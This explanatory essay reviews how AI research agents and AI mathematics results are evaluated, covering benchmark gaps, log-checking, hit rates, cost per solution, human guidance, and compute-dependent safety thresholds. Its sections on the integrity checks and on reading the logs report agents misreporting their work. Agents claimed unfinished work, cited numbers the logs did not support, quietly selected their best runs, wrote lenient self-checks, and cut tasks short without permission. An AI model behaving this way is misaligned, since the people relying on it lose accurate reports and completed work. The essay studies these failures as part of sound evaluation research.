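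It is harder to say how a person would have done. The most common failure, in 128 submissions, was missing or inadequate files, such as a time-stamped plan written before the experiments. Many good human papers lack such files too. No human paper has passed the rubrics either, because nobody has carried out the 15 follow-ups.

### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains little of the gap, because Claude Opus 5.5 took both tests and did well only in REE. The time allowed doesn't explain it either, since runs in *Into the Unknown* averaged 14.4 hours, more than REE's limit.

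The difference in what the graders examined explains much more. REE scores only the program, so an agent that improves it loses no points for describing its work inaccurately. The same agent would fail the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. Lee and colleagues recorded a missed scientific target in 83 of the 135 submissions, including 9 of the 15 from Claude Opus 5.5. If the graders had checked only the scientific targets, Opus 5.5's success rate could have been as high as 40% instead of zero. That is still less than half its rate in REE, and some of those apparent successes may rely on numbers that the logs don't support.

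A third test, *ARE-bench* (Huang, 2026), uses 75 tasks from researchers' real projects, including all the unfinished files and outdated versions. Three models passed about 69% of the tasks when the graders checked only the requested product and general good practice. When the graders also checked whether the agent had respected earlier decisions and the state of the project's files, the pass rates fell to between 28% and 40%.

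The agent's starting point also matters. REE's agents begin with a program that runs, so they can compare results before and after every change. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on FrontierCS 2, in which researchers at Berkeley deleted the central piece of code from each of 48 computer science papers. The agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that performs better than the original.

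| Test | What Claude Opus 5.5 started with | What counted as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **REE** | A working program | Beating an expert solution | 86 of 100 |
| **FrontierCS 2** | A program with its central part missing | Beating the authors' code | 28 of 48 |
| **Into the Unknown** | A paper, its code and data, and a direction | Meeting every condition | 0 of 15 |

The success rate falls as the agent has to do more of the work itself, but the tests also differ in other ways, including the time limit and the strength of the opponent. The models also rank differently from test to test, so the tests can't just be easier and harder measures of one ability. GPT-6 Astra did best in *Into the Unknown* but passed only 22 tasks in FrontierCS 2, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models.

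Tests of reproduction are another intermediate case. Lee and colleagues describe PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to replicate a machine learning paper from scratch and the result is graded with a rubric that the paper's authors helped to write. Such a test covers many stages of research but not the decision about what to investigate, and the grader knows what a successful result looks like. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a test at the other end of the range, with 25 machine learning problems on which agents have 12 hours to devise both their experiments and their measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target.

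A numerical score also gives full credit for combining methods that others invented. Xuan reports that the agents' best solutions in REE mostly adapted or combined established techniques. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports that, on five hard data science tasks from the competition site Kaggle, agents that rediscovered more of the techniques in the winning human entries generally scored higher. Combining known techniques is still a good way to get a faster program.

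The scientists in Lee and colleagues' study required some originality, but that requirement explains only some of the failures. The graders found problems with originality or the use of earlier literature in 63 submissions, including 34 of the 45 from openly available models. They also found that 120 submissions broke requirements about method or procedure, and 104 had weak analysis or explanation. Most of the difference between the two studies therefore seems to arise because REE's score leaves out whether the experiments were appropriate and accurately reported.

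### Comparing the paper with the logs

Of the 114 submissions that failed the integrity check, 90 described something different from what their code did. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. Only two contained results written directly into the code to look like the output of a calculation.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers had not been invented but came from a different experiment, measure or run in the agent's files. For example, a paper might report an accuracy of 91% for a new method when the 91% came from a run on an easier split of the data. The finding covers only numbers, so it is compatible with half of the submissions claiming work that the agent never finished.

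A program that checks a paper by searching the logs for each number in the text would find the 91%. In the labelled data, this kind of check accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that tests whether the words around a number identify the right result and fit it better than they fit similar values nearby. It certified 85 claims, and human readers could trace 78 of them (92%) to a suitable source.

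The stricter program certified only about a quarter of all claims, but readers could trace most of the others too. An evaluator who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right. A language model with the same evidence recognised more of the good claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest using both the program and the model, and sending doubtful cases to a person. Even a fully traceable number may come from a badly designed experiment.

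The grader also adds uncertainty, especially because GPT-6 Astra graded its own submissions and came first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a different company's model in a different harness. The new grader ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many submissions. If that held for all 135 submissions, about 31% would pass the integrity check instead of 16%. The ranking looks more trustworthy than the pass rate, but 30 submissions are too few to confirm either.

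Newer models passed the check more often. Claude Opus 5 passed on none of its 15 submissions and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and GPT-6 Astra on eleven. Any measured rate of false claims is therefore likely to go out of date quickly.

### Hidden data and selective reporting

An agent can also produce accurate but misleading numbers. Researchers usually set some data aside while they develop a method, then test the method on it at the end. If the agent looks at this held-out data earlier, it can fit its method to the data's accidental features, and the final score will be too high. In *Into the Unknown*, 23 submissions used held-out data during development. REE's hidden tests prevent this because the agent never sees the test data. When an agent designs its own experiment, it has to set the data aside itself, and the evaluator has to read the code and logs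 to check whether it did.

Selection among repeated runs has a similar effect. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) discusses Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tested whether agents can make progress in AI research and found that they could not. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report, as one reason, that the agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. The transcripts show that the agents knew what they were doing. Little of the improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow.

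Reporting only an agent's best score from many runs can overstate its progress. Suppose an agent trains the same model 20 times, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score will be on average about 1.9 points above the mean, even though the agent has made no improvement. A larger compute budget widens this gap because it allows more runs. Evaluators can avoid the problem by rerunning the best-scoring method with new random seeds and reporting the average of the new runs.

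### Where runs gain and lose ground

Two agents can reach the same score in very different ways, which matters to anyone trying to improve them. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) ran seven models three times each on 36 AutoLab tasks. The 756 runs cost about $100,000 in total. Each task has a starting program and an expert solution, as in REE, and a verifier scores the agent's work from 0 to 1.

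The team calculated three further scores from the record of each run. Solution framing measures how good the agent's best result was and how early the agent reached it. Execution measures how often the agent's changes produced a program that ran and gave correct results. Feedback control measures how much of its best result the agent still had at the end and how well it recovered when a change made things worse. The table covers three of the seven models.

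| Model | Average final score | Solution framing | Execution | Feedback control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same final score and identical framing scores. But Gemini produced broken programs more often, while GPT-5.5 was worse at keeping its gains, so a developer would need to fix different problems in each. Six of the seven models ended their runs with at least 93% of the best score they had reached, and the seventh kept only 80%.

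Agents' weak point also changed with the kind of task. When programming graphics chips, they had trouble finding a good approach (0.370 for framing) but rarely lost what they had gained (0.924 for feedback control). When they developed machine learning models, nearly every change ran (0.985 for execution), but feedback control fell to 0.743. This may be partly because training results are noisy, so an agent can mistake a lucky run for progress.

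The gap between the top and bottom models was 0.237 for the average score but only 0.122 for the best of three runs. Weaker models could often find a good solution, but not reliably. Notes from earlier tasks helped some models and misled others, raising DeepSeek V4 Pro's average by 0.093 and lowering Gemini's by 0.017.

Of the 252 best solutions, one for each model and task, only three passed a review for new methods. Language models made these judgments, so the exact number is uncertain, but it agrees with Xuan's description of the solutions in REE. The label "solution framing" also overstates what is being measured, which is how fast a verifier's score rises. That speed is a poor substitute for judging an idea, and it can't be measured when a task has no verifier.

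For tasks of that kind, people have to read the runs. Lee and colleagues examined 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them (91%). Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but left one setting out of the program that launched the experiments. It then wrote a completion check based on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check reported that all 41 runs were finished, and the agent kept relying on it, although four planned experiments had never started.

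In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote down the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method did worse than the existing one on all three materials in a transfer test and began writing the paper anyway. The scientist had asked for a method that met a stated target, and there was no deadline, so this case differed from those in which a human researcher might reasonably publish a negative result. In 21 runs, the agent reduced the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

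Some agents stop before their time runs out. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B, with a further-trained version, TerminalHorizon-27B, on four research tasks with a 12-hour limit. The further-trained model used all 12 hours each time.

| Task | Hours used by the original | Score of the original | Score after further training |
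|---|---|---|---|
| **Combining 3D scans** | 0.2 | 21.9 | 49.0 |
| **Estimating tidal friction** | 1.1 | 27.4 | 48.2 |
| **Strategy for the game 2048** | 1.3 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| **Routing robots** | 11.4 | 14.6 | 39.7 |

The longer runs don't explain the whole improvement. The original model spent 11.4 hours on the robots and still scored 25 points lower than its successor, so the extra training must have done more than make the model work longer. Chance may also have contributed, because each model attempted each task only once.

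### What a few runs can show

Reading logs closely takes so long that an evaluator can do it for only a few runs. Kapoor and colleagues call such studies of long, messy tasks open-world evaluations. In these evaluations, people can step in if a login page or rate limit blocks an agent that could otherwise do the work. In the App Store experiment, the agent needed help because it forgot where it had stored its credentials.

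These studies can show that something is possible and reveal behaviour that nobody thought to score, but they are much worse at comparing models. If two agents each attempt a task once, the difference between them may be smaller than the difference between two attempts by the same agent. Human help makes it hard to tell who did what, so Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to document every intervention. As with open problems, later agents may find a solution online.

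Evaluators can also miss things when they read logs closely. The log of one long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, which is too many for a person to read. Evaluators therefore use models to search it, and may overlook whatever they did not search for. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace the numbers in *Into the Unknown* only because its developers had released the files from every run.

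In another study of this kind, agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they judged the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. This finding agrees with *Into the Unknown* and does not rely on a rubric or an automatic grader, but the study covers only two questions.

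### Research judgment

Much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding what is worth doing, but the scientists in *Into the Unknown* had already decided this for the agents. In November, METR published tests of this skill alongside its latest time horizons. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

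The comparison with people makes the second result easier to interpret. Most research ideas are not very good, so to know what the designs' score of zero means, we would need to know how often METR's staff find a human colleague's proposal useful. The designs could also score zero whether they were nearly useful or hopeless.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation, and were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The gap between the two kinds of work fits how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to supply when a program can check the answer, as with REE's problems. It is difficult to supply when success takes months to show or people disagree about it, as with choosing a research direction.

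### Slow and noisy experiments

In *Into the Unknown*, longer runs were not associated with better papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran for a median of 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2.9, yet GPT-5.6 Sol met far more of the research conditions. Among a single agent's submissions, the correlation between running time and the share of conditions met was close to zero (−0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.14). This is limited evidence against large budgets, because the agents decided when to stop and may have worked longest on the tasks they found hardest. Lee and colleagues did not test whether continuing a given run would have improved it.

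A more basic reason to expect less from extra compute outside mathematics is that results can be harder to check. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts the cheap checks of mathematics and program search with biology, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

Suppose an agent needs one hour to plan an experiment, and the cells then need a week to grow. One round takes 169 hours. Making the agent ten times faster saves 54 minutes, or about 0.5%. In the colouring task, a check takes seconds, so almost all the time saved would go into trying more candidates. The laboratory could run a hundred experiments side by side, but it would have to pay for all of them, and it couldn't use the results of one to plan another.

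Noise adds to the cost. If measurements of the same thing vary with standard deviation σ, an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ between two versions needs roughly

n = 16 σ² / δ²

measurements of each, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. When σ is 4 and δ is 2, that is 64 measurements of each version. Detecting a difference half as large takes 256. The same formula applies to training runs in machine learning, so an agent looking for small improvements there can spend nearly all its budget on repetition. If it skips the repetition, it will often keep changes that did nothing.

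A laboratory agent also has to read its results correctly. *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, reports that OpenAI released a test of this skill, BioBasicsBench, on 6 November. OpenAI developed it with the enzyme design company Ligo. Its 100 tasks come from real experiments and give the model instrument readings and pictures of gels, bacterial colonies and microscope slides. A gel separates molecules such as DNA into bands by size, and a faint extra band may mean that the sample is contaminated. An agent that misses the band may plan a week of work on a false result, and further reasoning will not help until another experiment exposes the error.

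Compute can still help by improving the choice of experiments. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 drug targets, of which 10 work, and a laboratory test detects 80% of the real ones but also passes 5% of the others. Testing all 1,000 gives about 8 real hits and 50 false ones. If the model used more compute to narrow the list to 100 without losing any of the 10, the laboratory would do a tenth of the work and get about 8 real hits and 4 or 5 false ones. Generating more ideas of the same quality would cost more without changing the proportion of false hits. Zitnik proposes that scientists choose which experiments to run, while the AI system records which hypothesis led to each result.

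## What a solved problem shows about a model

A correct proof shows that a system could solve the problem once, with the compute and help it had. Epoch AI describes such a result as an existence proof. It doesn't show how often the system fails, how much the failed attempts cost, or who or what else contributed.

### Unreported failures

Suppose two companies each announce that their system has proved a famous conjecture, but one company tried seven conjectures and the other tried 700. Readers who saw only the proofs could not tell that the systems' hit rates, the share of attempted problems each solved, were 14% and 0.14%. The rate from the smaller trial is also much less certain. After one success in seven attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 58%, while after one in 700 it is almost certainly below 1%.

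Adamczewski and Bloom take up four complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made about this kind of evidence in a 2026 lecture. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the compute used, and they don't publish the prompts, which would show how much mathematicians steered the system. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically given different models the same problems.

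On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems by an early version of GPT-6 Astra, but did not give the share of attempted problems that the model solved. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI recalled that OpenAI's Noam Brown had mentioned other problems on which the model failed, including the Millennium problems. The commenter guessed that the model solved at most 1 to 5% of the problems it tried. Ten solutions would mean 200 attempted problems at 5%, or 1,000 at 1%. Nobody outside OpenAI could make a much better estimate.

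OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it said it had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The release covers 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%, so the rate for full solutions is about 6% of all the problems. They also mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. There is no reason to think the two sets of problems were equally hard, so the drop from 45% to 9% is not in itself alarming.

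Even a report that says how many problems an agent attempted needs to define what counts as a problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom rechecked the project and found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems. Only four of those were unambiguously resolved, because some of the statements were variants or single parts of a larger question. The same work can therefore count as nine, seven or four successes.

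A list fixed in advance prevents most of these difficulties, and Epoch AI offers its collection of open problems as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. When the Understanding AI comment appeared, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems in the collection. That 6% combines everybody's attempts, so it is not the success rate of any one system. Failures also became harder to see in June, when Epoch AI stopped displaying unsuccessful AI attempts on its website.

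### Open problems that already had solutions

In a 2026 study, Google DeepMind used its Gemini model on 700 Erdős conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the team first used AI to screen the answers, which were in ordinary mathematical language, and then had human experts evaluate the rest. The team counted 13 conjectures as addressed. The system had found apparently new solutions to five by itself, and solutions to the other eight were already in the literature.

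Eight of the 13 problems were not open, so the success rate on open problems is five out of 700, or 0.7%, rather than 1.9%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits the agent, Aletheia, with four solutions, which would give 0.6%. The true rate could be lower if somebody finds an old paper that solves one of the remaining problems. It could also be higher, since a screening model can reject a correct proof before any expert reads it.

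On a website like Bloom's, "open" means roughly that nobody has reported a solution to the site. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten Erdős problems whose published solutions went unnoticed until researchers searched for them with GPT-5. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some because people had rediscovered or verified older work. That is between five and six problems a month, so the 13 in the Gemini study equal a little over two months of ordinary progress.

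Finding a forgotten proof is useful, because mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that somebody had already solved, but it takes a different ability from devising a new proof. A model that reproduces an old argument without citing it can mislead an evaluator into thinking the model invented it. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and number 397 turned out to be a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Searching the literature again after the run is likely to work better than searching only beforehand, because the evaluator then has the proof and can look for its main idea, which may have appeared in a paper that never mentions the problem.

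The table collects the efforts for which a number of attempts is known.

| Effort | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini study of Erdős problems** | 700 problems | 5, apparently new | 0.7% |
| **Earlier proof search on Erdős problems** | 353 statements | 9 statements | 2.5% |
| **GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős** | 68 conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| **OpenAI's October release** | About 4,000 problems | About 234, by OpenAI's account | 6% |
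| **OpenAI's internal model on First Proof** | 10 questions | About 5 | 50% |

These shares are almost no help in judging which system is best, because the First Proof questions had short proofs that their contributors already knew, while Bloom chose the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures for being difficult. The First Proof row does show that full disclosure is possible. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented the company's attempts at all ten questions, including the failed ones.

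### Cost per solution

If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, a solution takes 1/p attempts on average and costs

c / p

If each attempt costs $2,000 and 2% of attempts succeed, then on average each solution takes 50 attempts and costs $100,000. An announcement that gave only the cost of the successful attempt would understate the cost per solution by a factor of 50.

*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions in its August results would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its Sol model. That is $200 per solution, or about $400 at the prices OpenAI later charged for GPT-6 Astra, which were about twice as high. If the guess of a 1 to 5% hit rate is right and a failure costs as much as a success, the cost per solution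 rises to between $8,000 and $40,000. Failures could easily cost more, because a system can stop when it finds a proof but otherwise runs until somebody stops it.

The calculation is more reliable for FrontierMath Erdős because Adamczewski and Bloom also published the cost of the failures. GPT-6 Astra's two successes cost $218 and $247. Its other 66 attempts count as $300 each, so the whole test comes to about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. With only two successes, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%, so the cost per solution could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $80,000.

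Astra accidentally received a larger budget than intended, which allows a second estimate of the cost per solution. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, and the failed attempts actually used $545 to $572 each. With the larger budget, Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the official score. Including that result and all the spending, each solution cost about $12,000. Nearly doubling the limit therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three at a similar cost per solution.

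That didn't continue when Adamczewski and Bloom made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Total spending passed $220,000. By the end Astra had settled five of the 68 conjectures, or one for every $44,000. Some of the money went on repeating successes, but 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures produced nothing.

Those 172 failures suggest that Astra's average success rate on these conjectures is below about 2% per attempt. They are weaker evidence about any single conjecture, because each received only two to five attempts. Three failures on one conjecture are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, so Astra might solve any one of the 56 on the next try. The formula has the same limitation. At a 2% hit rate, $100,000 buys one solution on average, but it may not be to the particular problem somebody cares about.

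A complete account would also include people's time. Experts judged the answers in the Gemini study, and people worked with the model to turn OpenAI's August proofs into manuscripts. Even if we count only tokens, the total for the Navier–Stokes proof more than doubles when it includes the other problems OpenAI tried in the same effort.

### Human guidance and earlier work

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) also describes the proof as the work of Alpöge with internal Claude models.

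By this account, both Alpöge and Claude contributed a lot. Choosing an approach to a problem that had been unsolved since 1859 may have been the most important decision in the project. Alpöge also says that Claude was ahead of him by the end. A mathematician has little reason to invent that, although Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. The result therefore shows that a strong mathematician working with this model could prove the Riemann hypothesis. We don't know whether the model could have done it alone, or whether someone who knew less number theory could have guided it to a proof.

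An evaluator can test what would have happened without a particular piece of help if the developer has saved the state of the run. This is more useful than giving each side a percentage of the credit, which would be hard to define, let alone measure. Suppose a researcher writes on the third day that the agent should try a different family of functions. The evaluator restores the run to the moment before that message, starts ten copies with it and ten without it, and compares how many reach the proof. The message mattered greatly if eight of the first group succeed and none of the second, and it made little difference if both groups succeed equally often. The test takes a lot of compute when a run lasts several days, but the evaluator could restrict it to the few messages with mathematical content.

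Other people's unpublished work can also help a model solve a problem. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University allege that OpenAI used leaked details of their research on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours led it to start its effort, and has offered to show the two researchers its prompts.

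The rumour was valuable even if it contained no mathematics. Six of the seven Millennium problems were open, so a credible report that two had been solved would raise the chance that any given one was within reach to about one in three. That is a good reason to spend millions of dollars then rather than a year later. The researchers can therefore fairly say that their work influenced what OpenAI did.

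The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI's agents also received part of the solution. If the company had known which problem had been solved, and how, it would have had less need to try all the open Millennium problems and both sides of the Navier–Stokes question. But OpenAI's staff passed findings from group to group in new prompts during the run, and each of those prompts could have introduced outside knowledge, perhaps unintentionally.

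The prompts would help settle the dispute, but they aren't enough, because the agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. An independent mathematician would need the date and contents of that copy, the staff's messages about the project, and the time-stamped logs up to the point where the idea of the shrinking vortex first appears, as well as dated drafts from Buckmaster and Alpöge and a list of who had seen them. The case for independent discovery is strong if the agents' logs show the idea growing out of failed attempts with no unexplained jump, and weak if the idea first appears fully formed in a prompt. Either way, the agents showed a remarkable ability by writing out and formally checking a very long proof.

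The dispute over Yang–Mills theory concerns published work. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that this theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026).

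A missing citation doesn't make a proof less correct, and OpenAI's system was entitled to build on earlier work, as all mathematicians do. But the finding affects what we can infer about the system, because finishing a programme that others had mostly completed is a smaller achievement than inventing it. Readers rely on citations to judge how much the system contributed. A log of the papers the agents opened, noting which lemmas came from each, would show this much better than a reference list written afterwards.

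Earlier AI results add to this difficulty. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Anyone working on the Riemann hypothesis after that could use this theorem, whether or not Alpöge and Claude did. An evaluator who compares a model that failed on a problem in August with one that succeeded in November has to check whether the problem became easier in between.

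### The model or the compute

Developers got most of the famous results of 2026 by using a new model and a large compute budget at the same time, so these results can't show that enough test-time compute will solve almost anything. The Navier–Stokes, unit distance, Aaronson–Ambainis and Riemann results all came from unreleased models.

Brown said that Astra had failed on the Millennium problems, and its successor solved one of them with 130 billion tokens. OpenAI has not said how many tokens Astra had. If it had only a few million, the difference in results might be mostly due to compute, but if it also had billions, the difference is mostly due to the model.

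To separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of a larger budget, an evaluator needs four sets of runs on the same problems. An older and a newer model each get a small budget and a large one, with the same harness, the same access to papers and no human help. Suppose there are 100 problems and the models solve the following numbers of them.

| | $300 per problem | $3,000 per problem |
|---|---|---|
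| **Older model** | 1 | 3 |
| **Newer model** | 6 | 18 |

In this invented example, spending ten times as much raises the number of problems solved from one to three for the older model and from six to eighteen for the newer one. Changing the model matters more, because the newer model solves six times as many problems at either budget. In relative terms, the extra compute helps both models equally, but it brings the newer model twelve more solutions and the older one only two. Both comparisons are correct, so the evaluator has to publish all four numbers.

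If the older model solves nothing at either budget, the table can't show whether more compute would have worked. The experiment is also expensive. Reliably telling a 3% hit rate from a 6% one takes about 750 problems for each combination of model and budget, or somewhat fewer if every combination uses the same problems. At $3,000 per attempt, two large-budget sets of 750 attempts would cost up to $4.5 million. That is a lot for an independent evaluator, but less than the list price of the tokens used on Navier–Stokes.

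The closest published work is Adamczewski and Bloom's. They gave all five models the same harness and limit of $300 per conjecture. Astra produced two solutions and the other models produced none. That difference alone could be luck, but Astra's additional attempts make luck very unlikely.

| Conjecture | Astra's successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| **#74** | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
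| **#126** | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| **#1** | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| **#548** | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| **#571** | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

On conjectures 74 and 126, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts and never needed more than $300. The other four models each tried both conjectures once, and all eight attempts failed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite getting about twice as many tokens per dollar. The set-up varied between Astra's extra attempts, but the gap in results is wide enough to attribute to the model.

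The other three rows show the effect of compute. Every successful attempt at them cost more than $300, so Astra would have failed within the official limit. Conjecture 1, from 1931, is perhaps the oldest open Erdős problem. According to the conjecture, if no two different selections from a set of n whole numbers have the same sum, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved it twice, with what seems to be the same argument, but one attempt took 27 hours and the other 84. A budget of $1,000 would have covered only one of them.

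The older models have not been tested with a large budget. Doing so on these five conjectures would be cheap, since one attempt by each of the four other models at $1,400 per conjecture would cost at most $28,000. The solutions are now public, but those models were trained before anyone had found them, and the agents in this test have no internet access. The comparison would favour Astra because it uses only problems that Astra solved. Still, if GPT-5.6 Sol solved conjecture 74 for $1,000, we would know that compute can partly make up for using an older model. If it failed repeatedly, we would have reason to doubt that.

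The harness seems to matter less than one might expect, at least on some problems. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agents memory, helper agents and an offline library of 476,000 mathematical papers. In OEIS Open, an earlier test on conjectures about integer sequences, neither the more elaborate agent nor the library improved on a basic agent with a few tools. This result may not hold for a team of 10,000 agents, because nobody has compared such a team with a simpler arrangement on the same problem.

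OpenAI's October release also suggests that the model matters. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and OpenAI puts the average at three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. A new model could therefore solve hundreds of open problems with a much smaller compute budget than the Navier–Stokes run had. The step towards the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used much more compute. A better model also makes a large compute budget more worthwhile, since newer models tend to gain more from additional tokens on ordinary mathematics benchmarks.

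### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

In December 2026, djbinder tried to measure the change in mathematics as a whole. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

This is hard to dismiss as evidence about the field. A ranking by mentions doesn't depend on what an AI company chooses to announce, and it favours problems that mathematicians had long discussed. *Q* (2026), a note on how much discovery has accelerated, uses older lists of problems, such as Hilbert's, for a similar purpose and calls the measure crude. If a ranking by mentions includes recent papers, it can rank solved problems too highly, because a problem attracts attention once somebody solves it.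 But this could hardly explain a jump from four in a year to 32 in half a year.

The analysis also gave little support to the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The AI share is close to that in OpenAI's October release.

However, 32 in 100 is not the chance that an AI system solves a famous problem, because the hundred are problems that people discuss, and nobody knows how many attempts each received. Four independent attempts at every problem would resolve about a third of them if each attempt had a 10% chance of success, and so would 40 attempts with a 1% chance each. But a mathematician with money for only one attempt would be ten times as likely to succeed in the first case.

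The count also combines different companies' models, budgets and amounts of human help, and one theorem can settle several problems at once. Famous problems probably receive far more attempts than obscure ones, so the proportion solved may be higher at the top of the list, even if those problems are harder. To turn the count into a success rate, the companies would have to disclose what attempts, if any, they made at the other 68 problems.

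## Safety tests when capability depends on compute

If a model fails to prove a conjecture that it could have proved with ten times the compute, little harm is done. A similar failure in a safety test matters much more, because a company may release the model after wrongly concluding that it lacks a dangerous ability. The leading AI companies test new models for such abilities, which include helping somebody make a biological weapon. They also publish frameworks that set danger thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

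Suppose a threshold is a score of θ on a set of dangerous tasks, and S(b) is the model's score with a budget of b. The budget at which the model reaches the threshold is

b* = the smallest b for which S(b) ≥ θ

If an agent scores below θ in tests up to a budget of B, the evaluator has shown only that b* is larger than B. The result doesn't apply to anyone who uses a larger budget.

AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. If the score rises by the same amount each time the token budget doubles, it is 17.5% at 10 million. With a safety threshold of 20%, an evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens would clear a model that would exceed the threshold at 50 million.

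### Brown's argument

Noam Brown of OpenAI described this problem in a June 2026 interview on the No Priors podcast, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. He starts from the claim that a model's ability now depends on its budget. GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $10, so evaluators could ignore the budget. A current model can do far more with $10,000 than with $10, and still more with $10 million.

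Companies developed many of their safety frameworks around the time ChatGPT appeared, when a model's budget hardly mattered. Brown says the frameworks therefore assess what a model can do without specifying its budget, though some are better than others.

Brown thinks that evaluators can no longer raise the budget far enough for an agent's score to stop rising. With a reasonable harness, he says, GPT-5.5 and similar models can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks. The only way to be sure what an agent can do in six months is to run it for six months, but companies release new models every two or three months. Testing a model fully would mean delaying its release, which competition discourages. Brown concludes that nobody knows the upper limit of any current model's ability. He declined to say whether companies should release the models anyway.

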